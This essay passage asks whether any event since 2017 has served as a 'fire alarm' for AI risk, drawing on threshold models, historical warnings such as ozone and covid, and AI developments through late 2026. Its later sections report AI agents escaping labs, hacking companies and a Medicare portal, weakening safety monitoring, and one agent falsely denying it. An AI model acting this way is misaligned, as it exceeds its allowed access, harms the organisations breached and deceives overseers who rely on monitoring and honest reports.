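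Friendships make the outcome even harder to predict. A woman who will join once half the crowd has joined stays out if only 48 out of 100 people have. But suppose she has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them have joined, and she gives each friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. She then counts 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendships can also break a chain, because the next person in line may be paying attention to people who haven't joined. When Granovetter's team added friendships to the crowd in which all 100 had acted, the most common result was that only one person did.

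Real people are less exact about their thresholds, and this can help a group act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), Macy and Evtushenko let people sometimes act a little before their threshold or fail to act after it. In one version, a person who wants to see two others act but has seen only one will join anyway about 45% of the time, so the gap in Granovetter's second crowd would soon close. This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability. It could also start a movement that nobody was prepared to lead. If a hundred people are each willing to act once one other person has, nobody ever acts in Granovetter's version, but in this one somebody soon acts by accident.

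It is unclear how much randomness to expect. A scientist is less likely to risk her job on impulse than a person in a crowd is to shout on impulse. The model also leaves out people who do less when others do more, as in the seizure experiment, and members of a rival group who become more resistant as the worried group grows.

The model also doesn't show whether the crowd will act in time. If each round took a month, everyone in the first crowd would eventually act, but that would take more than eight years, and 40 people would still not have acted after five. Yudkowsky could accept the model and reply that we have only five years.

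### Six warnings

| Danger | First warning | Evidence when people acted | Cost of acting | Was one event decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ozone layer | 1974 | A theory, computer models and an unexplained hole over Antarctica | Moderate, with substitutes in sight | Disputed |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | No known accident | A pause in some experiments, then safety rules | No |
| A German atomic bomb | 1939 | A chain reaction looked possible | Delayed papers and credit | The outbreak of war helped |
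| Year 2000 computer problem | 1970s | Certain fault, uncertain consequences | Several hundred billion dollars | No, but there was a deadline |
| Climate change | 1896 | Strong by the 1990s, and much stronger since | Very high | No |
| Covid-19 | December 2019 | Overwhelmed hospitals in Italy | Extremely high | Italy's outbreak, for much of Europe |

### Ozone

The ozone layer is the best example in support of Grace's view. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Other researchers had already worked out that chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation, but nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

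According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, the US Congress responded quickly, holding hearings before the end of the year and then dealing first with "nonessential" uses such as spray cans, which already had substitutes. The closest thing to a fire alarm Grace found was a 1976 report in which the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory. She compares it to one person smelling smoke, going to look for the fire, and coming back to tell her friends.

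The case for action weakened for a time after 1982, when the Academy suggested that the threat might be smaller than scientists had thought, and opponents of regulation used this. Governments were still relying mainly on theory when they signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to limit CFCs. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss outside the polar regions. The models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions, and the few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had fallen. Scientists announced firm evidence of losses over populated regions in March 1988, six months after the signing.

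The discovery of the ozone hole might have been decisive. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic, so embarrassment may have caused some delay here too. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the discovery with spurring governments to agree on the treaty. Benedick disagrees, saying that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly because it didn't fit the models and might have had natural causes. The negotiators decided to leave it out of their discussions.

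In *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, Grevsmühl and Briday (2023) accept that this was the official policy but doubt that it stopped people from thinking about the hole. The British paper had a plain graph, but NASA, the US space agency, turned 140,000 daily measurements into maps with a few vivid colours, in which anyone could see a hole the size of a continent. The maps appeared in newspapers, at Senate hearings and in presentations to diplomats. Robert Watson, the scientist who chaired the international assessment, later said that the hole had made an impression on the negotiators, especially the Europeans. The hole may well have brought agreement sooner, but it didn't start the process, because governments had signed a framework convention in Vienna two months before the British paper came out.

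(Benedick also repeats the story that satellites had missed the hole because their computers were programmed to throw out such low readings. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, warns that people who think they know why NASA didn't report it first may well be wrong.)

The public played a small part in the Montreal Protocol. In a poll taken the winter after the signing, Americans ranked ozone fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, according to Pielke, and fewer than half were seriously concerned. Most of the resistance came from people with money at stake rather than people afraid of looking foolish. Benedick's team once found an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. Supporters had to persuade a few hundred scientists, officials and executives, which is far easier than creating common knowledge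 in a whole society.

### Scientists who held back

Molecular biologists restrained themselves on even less evidence. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. More scientists became concerned as techniques improved for making recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked others to suspend certain experiments. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments.

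Nobody had fallen ill, and there was no dramatic event. Grace sees this as concern that grew from a few people, while other scientists opposed it until the end. The pause lasted some months and affected a small field whose members knew each other and mostly depended on the same public funders. As experience accumulated, the feared harms didn't appear and the authorities relaxed the rules. The biologists had acted early, but some of them came to think that they had overreacted.

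Szilard's campaign for secrecy about fission was harder because any one group could end the secrecy by publishing, whereas Granovetter's crowd doesn't need everyone to join and each additional person helps. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris early in 1939 to ask for restraint. Joliot's group published its results on neutrons that spring anyway, and the campaign collapsed. It succeeded the next year, during the war in Europe, when American physicists agreed to hold back papers on fission.

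By 1940 Fermi had measured how few neutrons pure graphite absorbs, and he kept the result to himself. German physicists had a higher figure for absorption and turned to heavy water, which was scarce, though historians disagree about how much difference this made. The physics had become more worrying since 1939, but the war had also made it seem patriotic to withhold a paper, which a year earlier had risked looking paranoid.

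### A danger with a date

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s. Governments and companies then began a huge effort to find and correct the faulty code, and very few serious failures followed.

Social pressure was a minor obstacle to fixing the Y2K bug because so little was open to dispute. Anyone could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened, and everybody knew the deadline. People could put the work off for twenty years and still finish on time. None of this is true of AGI, so Y2K is weak evidence about whether people will act on a danger whose date and mechanism are both uncertain.

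The Y2K repairs show how hard it is to judge a precaution afterwards, since nobody can check what would have happened without it. Some countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few problems at the new year. Critics concluded that much of the money had been wasted, while defenders replied that those countries depended less on old computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

### Climate change and covid-19

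Climate change is the strongest evidence that a society can know about a danger for a long time and still do too little. Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that it resembles ozone depletion so closely that many Americans confuse the two. Both come from long-lived gases that many countries emit, and no country can solve either problem alone. Scientists had described the warming effect by 1896, and by the time of the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, the evidence for it was much better than the evidence for ozone loss had been when the Montreal Protocol was negotiated. Yet the United States, which had led the effort to adopt the Montreal Protocol, refused to ratify Kyoto.

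Sunstein explains why the United States supported the Montreal Protocol but not Kyoto by the costs and benefits that American officials saw. They expected the Montreal Protocol to prevent so much harm to Americans that it would have been worth carrying out even if no other country did. Prominent studies suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States more than it would gain, perhaps even if everyone complied. Sunstein doesn't endorse these estimates, and others thought they left out much of the harm from warming, but officials acted on them. If he is right, the main obstacle to Kyoto was its expected cost relative to its benefits, rather than weak evidence or fear of embarrassment. A fire alarm that made worry about the climate respectable would not have lowered that cost.

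Covid-19 had something close to an actual alarm when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, with fewer than a hundred confirmed cases outside China. Taiwan had already been checking passengers from Wuhan for a month. Most European governments still waited until March, when patients overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy. Countries, including some with few cases, then closed their schools one after another within about two weeks, which looks a lot like Granovetter's crowd. Britain ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, more than seven weeks after the declaration.

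This was extremely fast by the standards of climate policy, but if infections double every three and a half days, each week of delay quadruples them. People had grown more concerned through evidence, discussion and imitation, much as Grace describes, but it still took too long. Her account is therefore more reassuring about dangers that grow slowly.

### Events that open a window

Political scientists who study how sudden events change policy mostly find that an event alone isn't enough. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that governments make major changes when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable. A disaster can briefly bring these together, opening what he called a policy window. People who have spent years preparing a proposal can then push it through, if they are quick.

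In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or suggestive of worse harm to come. Policymakers and the public learn of them at almost the same time, which makes them close to common knowledge. Their effects varied with whether organised groups used them to push for change. After earthquakes in the United States, groups of engineers and scientists pressed for better preparation, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

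The ozone hole fits this research well. When it appeared, a group of countries including the United States and Canada was already pushing for controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, and companies had begun to develop substitutes. Without that preparation, maps of the hole might have led only to more research.

Even an event that nobody could miss may leave people unsure what to do. Grace considers the bombing of Hiroshima a natural moment for the whole world to take nuclear weapons seriously, but she can't say what response would have been the equivalent of leaving a burning building. For Japan the obvious response was to surrender, but it still hadn't done so three days later.

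Personal experience of a danger doesn't reliably change minds either. In *How to Prove Anything with the Weather*, Quoß and Rudolph (2026) followed almost 3,000 Swiss residents through two record-breaking summers and tested 34 definitions of extreme weather. Under 31 of them, people exposed to more extreme weather were no more or less in favour of strict climate policy. Two definitions gave a small increase in support and one a small decrease. The more exposed residents hadn't noticed that their weather was more extreme. But the study compares residents with each other, so it would miss any change that the heat caused in everyone at once, such as through the national news.

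How evidence is presented may also matter. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed nearly 800 Americans a graph about a fictional town. Some saw its average winter temperature over eighty years, and others saw only whether its lake had frozen each year. The trend was equally strong in both graphs, but people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The result was similar with data from real lakes.

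A second experiment suggested why. The data changed gradually, but 73% of the people who saw the lake graph thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more about when the supposed shift had happened. A statistical model designed to look for sudden shifts tended to make the same mistake. It could treat a slightly warmer year as normal variation in the temperature data, but the lake data showed only whether the lake had frozen.

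Progress in AI is also gradual, and people might notice it more if they heard about it as a list of things that machines can or can't yet do. Agreement on when things changed might also help people act together. But the sudden shift was an illusion, and the participants only gave ratings, so we don't know if any of them would have done anything differently. Research on climate messages gives reason for caution. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) repeated earlier work on three well-known ways of presenting climate change and found limited evidence that any of them persuaded people. In a larger study, though, six of the ten most-cited messages had some effect.

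### Warnings that led nowhere

One critic of Grace replied that covid-19, the Challenger disaster, Chernobyl and global warming refute her, because in each case people had warnings and the disaster happened anyway. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching, because the rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. At Chernobyl three months later, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered the control rods, and the reactor's power surged. Some Soviet specialists had known for years that lowering the rods could briefly increase the power, but nobody had properly explained the danger to the operators.

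These cases show that a good warning is not enough, but Grace doesn't claim that it is. Challenger and Chernobyl are also poor tests of what societies do, because the public never heard the engineers' warnings and so could not take up their concern. The few insiders who knew had superiors who wanted to go ahead. Concern can spread from person to person only if people can hear each other. This is a serious problem for AI, because companies hold much of the best evidence and can decide what to publish.

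Climate change and covid-19 are better objections because the warnings were public. They show that open discussion can be too slow, or can leave people convinced but unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices. That is reason enough not to assume that societies will generally act in time. But it doesn't support Yudkowsky's account in particular, because people acted on covid-19 without agreeing about it, and many countries have cut emissions while people still argue about climate policy.

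### Choosing the cases

These examples don't give a success rate. Grace listed dangers she happened to know about, and she says that thinking of examples is not her strength. Her best case, the ozone layer, may also be very unusual. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, González and Zaelke (2025) describe it as the first and only planetary system that people have endangered and then pulled back towards health. People also learned of the danger partly by luck, since the chemists who discovered it hadn't set out to find fault with CFCs.

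Her critic's list has the opposite bias. Investigators search the files for ignored warnings after a disaster but not after a safe flight, so we rarely hear about warnings that were wrong or that people quietly acted on. To learn how often societies respond in time, a researcher would have to collect warnings before their outcomes were known and follow them all. The cases we have can only show that early action is possible and suggest what makes it easier.

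Several things made early action easier in the ozone case. The first step, giving up some spray cans, required little sacrifice. DuPont, which made a quarter of the world's CFCs, had patented a process in 1980 for making a leading substitute and could expect to profit from a ban. Countries stood to gain even if others didn't join. About 150 scientists from different countries had produced a shared assessment, which made it harder for each government to rely on its own experts. The treaty also let governments begin with modest limits and tighten them as they learned more. It covered eight chemicals at first and eventually more than ninety.

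Asilomar had several of the same advantages, but Kyoto lacked the most important ones. Halting the development of more capable AI would be more like Kyoto, because a company or country that stopped alone would give up a great deal and might only hand the lead to a rival. Smaller measures, such as letting outsiders test a model before its release, require much less sacrifice and are easier to tighten later. The history of ozone suggests that governments could adopt such measures while experts still disagree about the danger and most of the public is not paying attention.

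## Has anything since 2017 worked as a fire alarm for AI?

To judge whether any event since 2017 has been the fire alarm that Yudkowsky said would never come, it helps to ask whether nearly everyone saw it, whether people knew that others had seen it, whether it made concern respectable, and whether it led to agreement on what to do. A fire bell in a well-drilled office meets all four criteria. No AI event has led to agreement on what to do, but a resignation in September 2026 came surprisingly close to meeting the other three. What followed casts doubt on the idea that embarrassment was the main thing holding people back.

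### ChatGPT and the open letters

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about two months later it had an estimated 100 million users. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023. Most people who hadn't tried ChatGPT had heard about it from someone who had, so ChatGPT does well on the first two tests. But some people thought a machine that could write a passable essay on anything must be on the way to general intelligence, while others pointed to the facts it invented and called it autocomplete.

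Concern became respectable because well-known people expressed it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that May to speak freely, and that he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

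Later in May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) says the signatories included the three most cited living scientists in the field, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. A student who feared that her professors would laugh at her could now show them the list of signatories.

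Neither document produced agreement on what to do. No leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the March letter, launched his own AI company that year. The extinction statement attracted so many eminent signatories partly because it didn't commit them to any particular action, so someone who wanted a worldwide halt could sign it alongside someone who wanted a bigger budget for his own safety team.

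Governments did respond. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training certain powerful models, and to share the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* reported that, at Britain's request, six leading companies also published their plans for managing risks. Britain then hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration accepting that advanced AI might do catastrophic harm.

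### Barnett's case against an "inattentive humanity"

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that these events disproved an assumption common in stories about AI risk. He called it the "assumption of an inattentive humanity", meaning that people either don't see the danger until it is too late or see it and do little. His examples included Yudkowsky's essay and a story by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn. In Hobbhahn's story, one AI tries to escape from its data centre, another hacks a computing cluster, and the public forgets such incidents as quickly as it would forget an oil spill.

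Stefan Schubert had objected to Hobbhahn's story on the grounds that people know what an oil spill is and don't expect one spill to lead to many more. He argued that people would probably react quite differently to an AI accident, because it would involve a new, poorly understood technology that was becoming more powerful every year. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened this point. Governments had reacted while AI was still fairly harmless and hardly affected the economy, and the timing suggested they were responding to the new language models rather than to lobbying by people worried about AI.

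He expected the attention to last, for three reasons. People think ahead and often listen to well-informed experts. AI would improve noticeably over years, so researchers would have time to demonstrate how models fail and study each failure. And people naturally care whether AI kills them.

Barnett also thought that Yudkowsky's pessimism came from a mistaken picture of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had described a small team in a basement building an AI that learns to rewrite itself, and he expected the resulting intelligence explosion to take weeks or hours. In that scenario, nobody would regulate AI beforehand because nobody would see it coming. But if AI spreads through the economy for years first, people have plenty to react to. By 2023, Yudkowsky had reportedly accepted that he was wrong to expect AI to shoot straight past the human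 level.

Barnett gave a 60% to 90% probability that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, a regulator might require companies to test a model in a realistic simulation, or to alter its internal settings until it was "drunk" and then question it. He worried more about hasty rules than about having none, and cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as an example. It passed with strong bipartisan support and made it illegal to break a digital lock even when the copying itself did not infringe copyright.

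This is a good argument against the idea that nobody would pay attention. It is a weaker argument against the 2017 prediction, which already allowed for a considerable shift in opinion. Some people concluded in 2023 that the prediction had been wrong and that the alarm had rung. Others replied that the concern might last about a year, so that when dangerous systems did arrive, people would dismiss the subject as an old worry from 2023.

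### What became of the 2023 measures

Public talk of extinction faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how people moved on and began using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. But a vaguer unease remained. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in 2025.

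President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded around the time of the summit, still tests models, now as the AI Security Institute. The summits continued, but the one in Paris in February 2025 focused much more on investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration.

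Later laws have proved more durable. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

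SB 53 doesn't prescribe the kind of deception tests Barnett had in mind, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. His forecast runs for another eight years. But the measure he treated as the clearest sign of a change was also the easiest to undo, because a president could revoke it alone.

### Agents that broke loose

Something like Hobbhahn's story happened in 2026. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. The agents soon reached the internet, and in July they hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing.

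People remembered the incident. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. But people still disagreed about what the incident showed. Nathan Lambert, who writes the blog Interconnects, thought the agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, using skills nobody knew they had, and he considered this good news. A reader replied that people will always give AI some faulty or malicious instructions, so an agent that hacks a company to complete its task is dangerous even if it is obedient.

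Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age quoted the prime minister as calling the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", and reported in November that the government was planning tougher rules. The breach might have been a fair candidate for a fire alarm in Australia, but for three months hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have reacted to it.

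On 20 October, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. The company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

One company did act on this kind of evidence. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI acted without an alarm or anyone else's agreement. The pause was short, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

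### A resignation that everyone saw

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Five days later his post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. By Lichtenberg's count, Coxon's was at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023, and some of the earlier ones involved more senior people.

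The number of views overstates how many people saw the post, because X can count the same person more than once. But newspapers and broadcasters also covered the story, so it does well on the first test. It does unusually well on the second, because X shows the view count beneath each post. Anyone who read Coxon's warning there could see roughly how widely it had spread, and knew that other readers could see this too.

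Coxon's former colleagues did the most to make the concern respectable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan "clearly on track". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

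Politicians joined in within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Even Émile Torres, a critic of the people who warn of extinction, wrote that the idea had "officially gone mainstream", but attributed this to a coordinated publicity effort (Torres 2026, in *AI Safety, Explained*).

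Coxon said in his thread that AI executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". If so, their public calm would have helped reassure outsiders and perhaps one another, as in the smoke experiment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they had been hiding once they see others do so. The response looks very much like Granovetter's crowd, with Hubinger as one of the first to follow.

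### Why September?

Lichtenberg's explanation partly supports Yudkowsky's view that any panic would come for bad reasons and at an accidental time. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September a warning about AI companies had a receptive audience. Once the post was spreading, its popularity could make it seem more credible, even though the number of views isn't evidence of whether Coxon is right. Research on such cascades suggests that arbitrary factors, such as the timing of an early post, can start one.

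Publicity also helped the story spread. The Wall Street Journal ran an interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and another prominent critic of the AI labs was on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert regards this as ordinary media planning by people who had no idea how big the story would become.

He attributes the timing to developments in AI. For years, warnings about AI risk had failed to spread, but by September the Hugging Face attack and an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, had made people more receptive. These are good reasons to take AI more seriously, so the panic was less arbitrary than Yudkowsky had expected. Grace's account, in which evidence slowly accumulates until brave people speak up, fits the year well, though she would probably have expected the early speakers to have more effect.

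Some people thought the alarm was false. *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026) compares it to a cruel prank its author played in his first year at university. He and some friends ran into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. Students screamed, yanked out cables and ran from the room, and the pranksters couldn't stop the panic. The story is a useful contrast to the smoke experiment, because these students were also in a group but reacted at once to people who seemed to know what was happening.

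Others objected to the focus on extinction rather than to the evidence. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI in war while executives get rich. Lambert thinks the risk of total extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but takes AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure seriously. He complains that the events of September made this middle position harder to hold. He fears that more sceptics will now dismiss all safety work as the product of mass delusion, and that people who worry about AI will be expected to worry about extinction.

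Coxon had an answer to the suspicion that lab staff exaggerate the danger to raise their employers' value. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

### No agreed way out

Although Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be needed, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, which was what people were supposed to do. Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but recommended nearly the opposite, writing that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

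Disagreement was just as strong among people who wanted to slow down. In October Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies, while others thought they could do more good by staying. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that campaigners had launched Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and within a week a co-founder of Anthropic had criticised their way of measuring that gap.

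More than a thousand people signed a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Pinker signed it and days later published an essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), distinguishing AI safety from AI doom. The signatories agreed that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its warnings, but with such different views they could hardly have agreed on whether the warnings were true.

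Antitrust law may also be an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work needn't wait for an exemption.

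On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a much more modest agreement, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a set of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that "super intelligence" in the accord just means AI, because Trump prefers that term. The administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported on 6 December that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

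### What the polls measure

The best-documented change in American opinion in 2026 concerns data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, which makes data centres less popular than nuclear plants. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, later moved to pause or restrict construction.

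This opposition may slow AI more than any letter has. But most opponents would probably be satisfied if electricity were cheaper and the data centres were built elsewhere, so their opposition is poor evidence that they fear AGI.

Coleman (2026), in *5 ALARM FIRE ALERT*, writes that 68% of American voters, including 63% of Republicans, favour pausing the most advanced AI and banning superintelligence. He names no pollster, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The November midterm elections are better evidence that voters care about AI. Candidates who backed AI regulation did well, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, but voters choose candidates for many reasons.

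None of these polls measures pluralistic ignorance, which would require comparing what people think about AI risk with what they think most others believe. Before September, people probably underestimated others' concern, at least inside the AI companies. They may now overestimate it because, as Lichtenberg warns, a cascade can make agreement look much wider than it is. Lambert believes that a substantial group of staff at the leading laboratories share Coxon's views, but isn't sure that they are a majority.

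### People who sounded their own alarm

Some people have decided not to wait for a public signal. In *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026), a software engineer explained why he was ready to raise the alarm after considering it for more than three years. His employer had told him to stop writing code and leave it to AI. Within a few weeks, a model had solved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and another had broken out of its test environment and hacked a competent organisation. At the 2026 RoboCup, the robot footballers looked capable of playing on the same pitch as toddlers for the first time.

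He planned to quadruple his donations to AI safety, which had been very small, and perhaps start a local campaign group. He would keep his job and most of his savings. This was a sensible response that required fairly little sacrifice, and he had a good reason to announce it. He doubted there would ever be an obvious moment for everyone to act together, so he hoped going first might persuade others to follow. He also invited readers to tell him if he was too early.

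One reader's reply shows why such announcements may have little effect. When someone suggested an introductory course, the reader said he was discouraged because he had no doctorate or distinguished career and didn't think he would qualify for work in the field. His difficulty was that he couldn't see anything useful to do, not that he was embarrassed about being worried.

An earlier attempt went worse. In April 2022, months before ChatGPT, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) called on leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, to declare an emergency. Written after a week of impressive research papers, it put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Commenters pointed out that it offered no plan. One feared that the movement would use up its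 credibility for nothing, and another that governments would rush into bad policy to show that they were doing something.

He withdrew the call within days and apologised, telling readers to adjust their view of his opinions accordingly, but he stood by his estimate. The retraction did some damage to his reputation, which is the kind of harm Yudkowsky thinks people fear, although one commenter praised him for it. He withdrew the call because of the objection that an alarm without a plan wouldn't help, and that objection still applied to Coxon four years later.

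### How much of the prediction held

Yudkowsky's statements in 2025 were closer to his essay than to Barnett's view. *The Problem*, which he wrote with several MIRI colleagues, describes the pace of AI as catching governments and voters "flat-footed". That September he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist, and that someone had to say what was happening and see how the world responded.

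Yudkowsky's book with Soares got a warmer response than his 2017 essay would have suggested. It became a bestseller and drew praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Bengio, and a congressman held it up in Congress in January 2026. A year after publication, Yudkowsky and his co-authors wrote that a lot had changed, but they were still asking for everyone's help.

Attention to AI risk has grown the most. The 2026 surge has already led to an accord and featured in an election, though three months is too short to know whether it will outlast the 2023 surge. The respectability of worrying about AI has grown almost as much, and more than Yudkowsky expected before AGI. A researcher can now say publicly that his employer's product may kill everyone without losing his job. He may still be ridiculed, but some senators and Nobel laureates share his concern.

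There is still little agreement, except on the need for some auditing. Some action has been taken, but most of it has been small and easy to reverse. For example, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 but had lifted the restrictions by 6 July. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) write in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that the companies are going full speed ahead "even as they practically beg for regulation or a global pause".

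The narrow prediction has therefore held, mainly because of the fourth test. One can object that this test is unfair, since Yudkowsky asked only for an event that made it acceptable to act, and people seldom agree on a remedy before they start. But he did mean an event that would make it common knowledge that action was due. In December 2026 many well-informed people still deny that action is due, and those who accept it have very different actions in mind.

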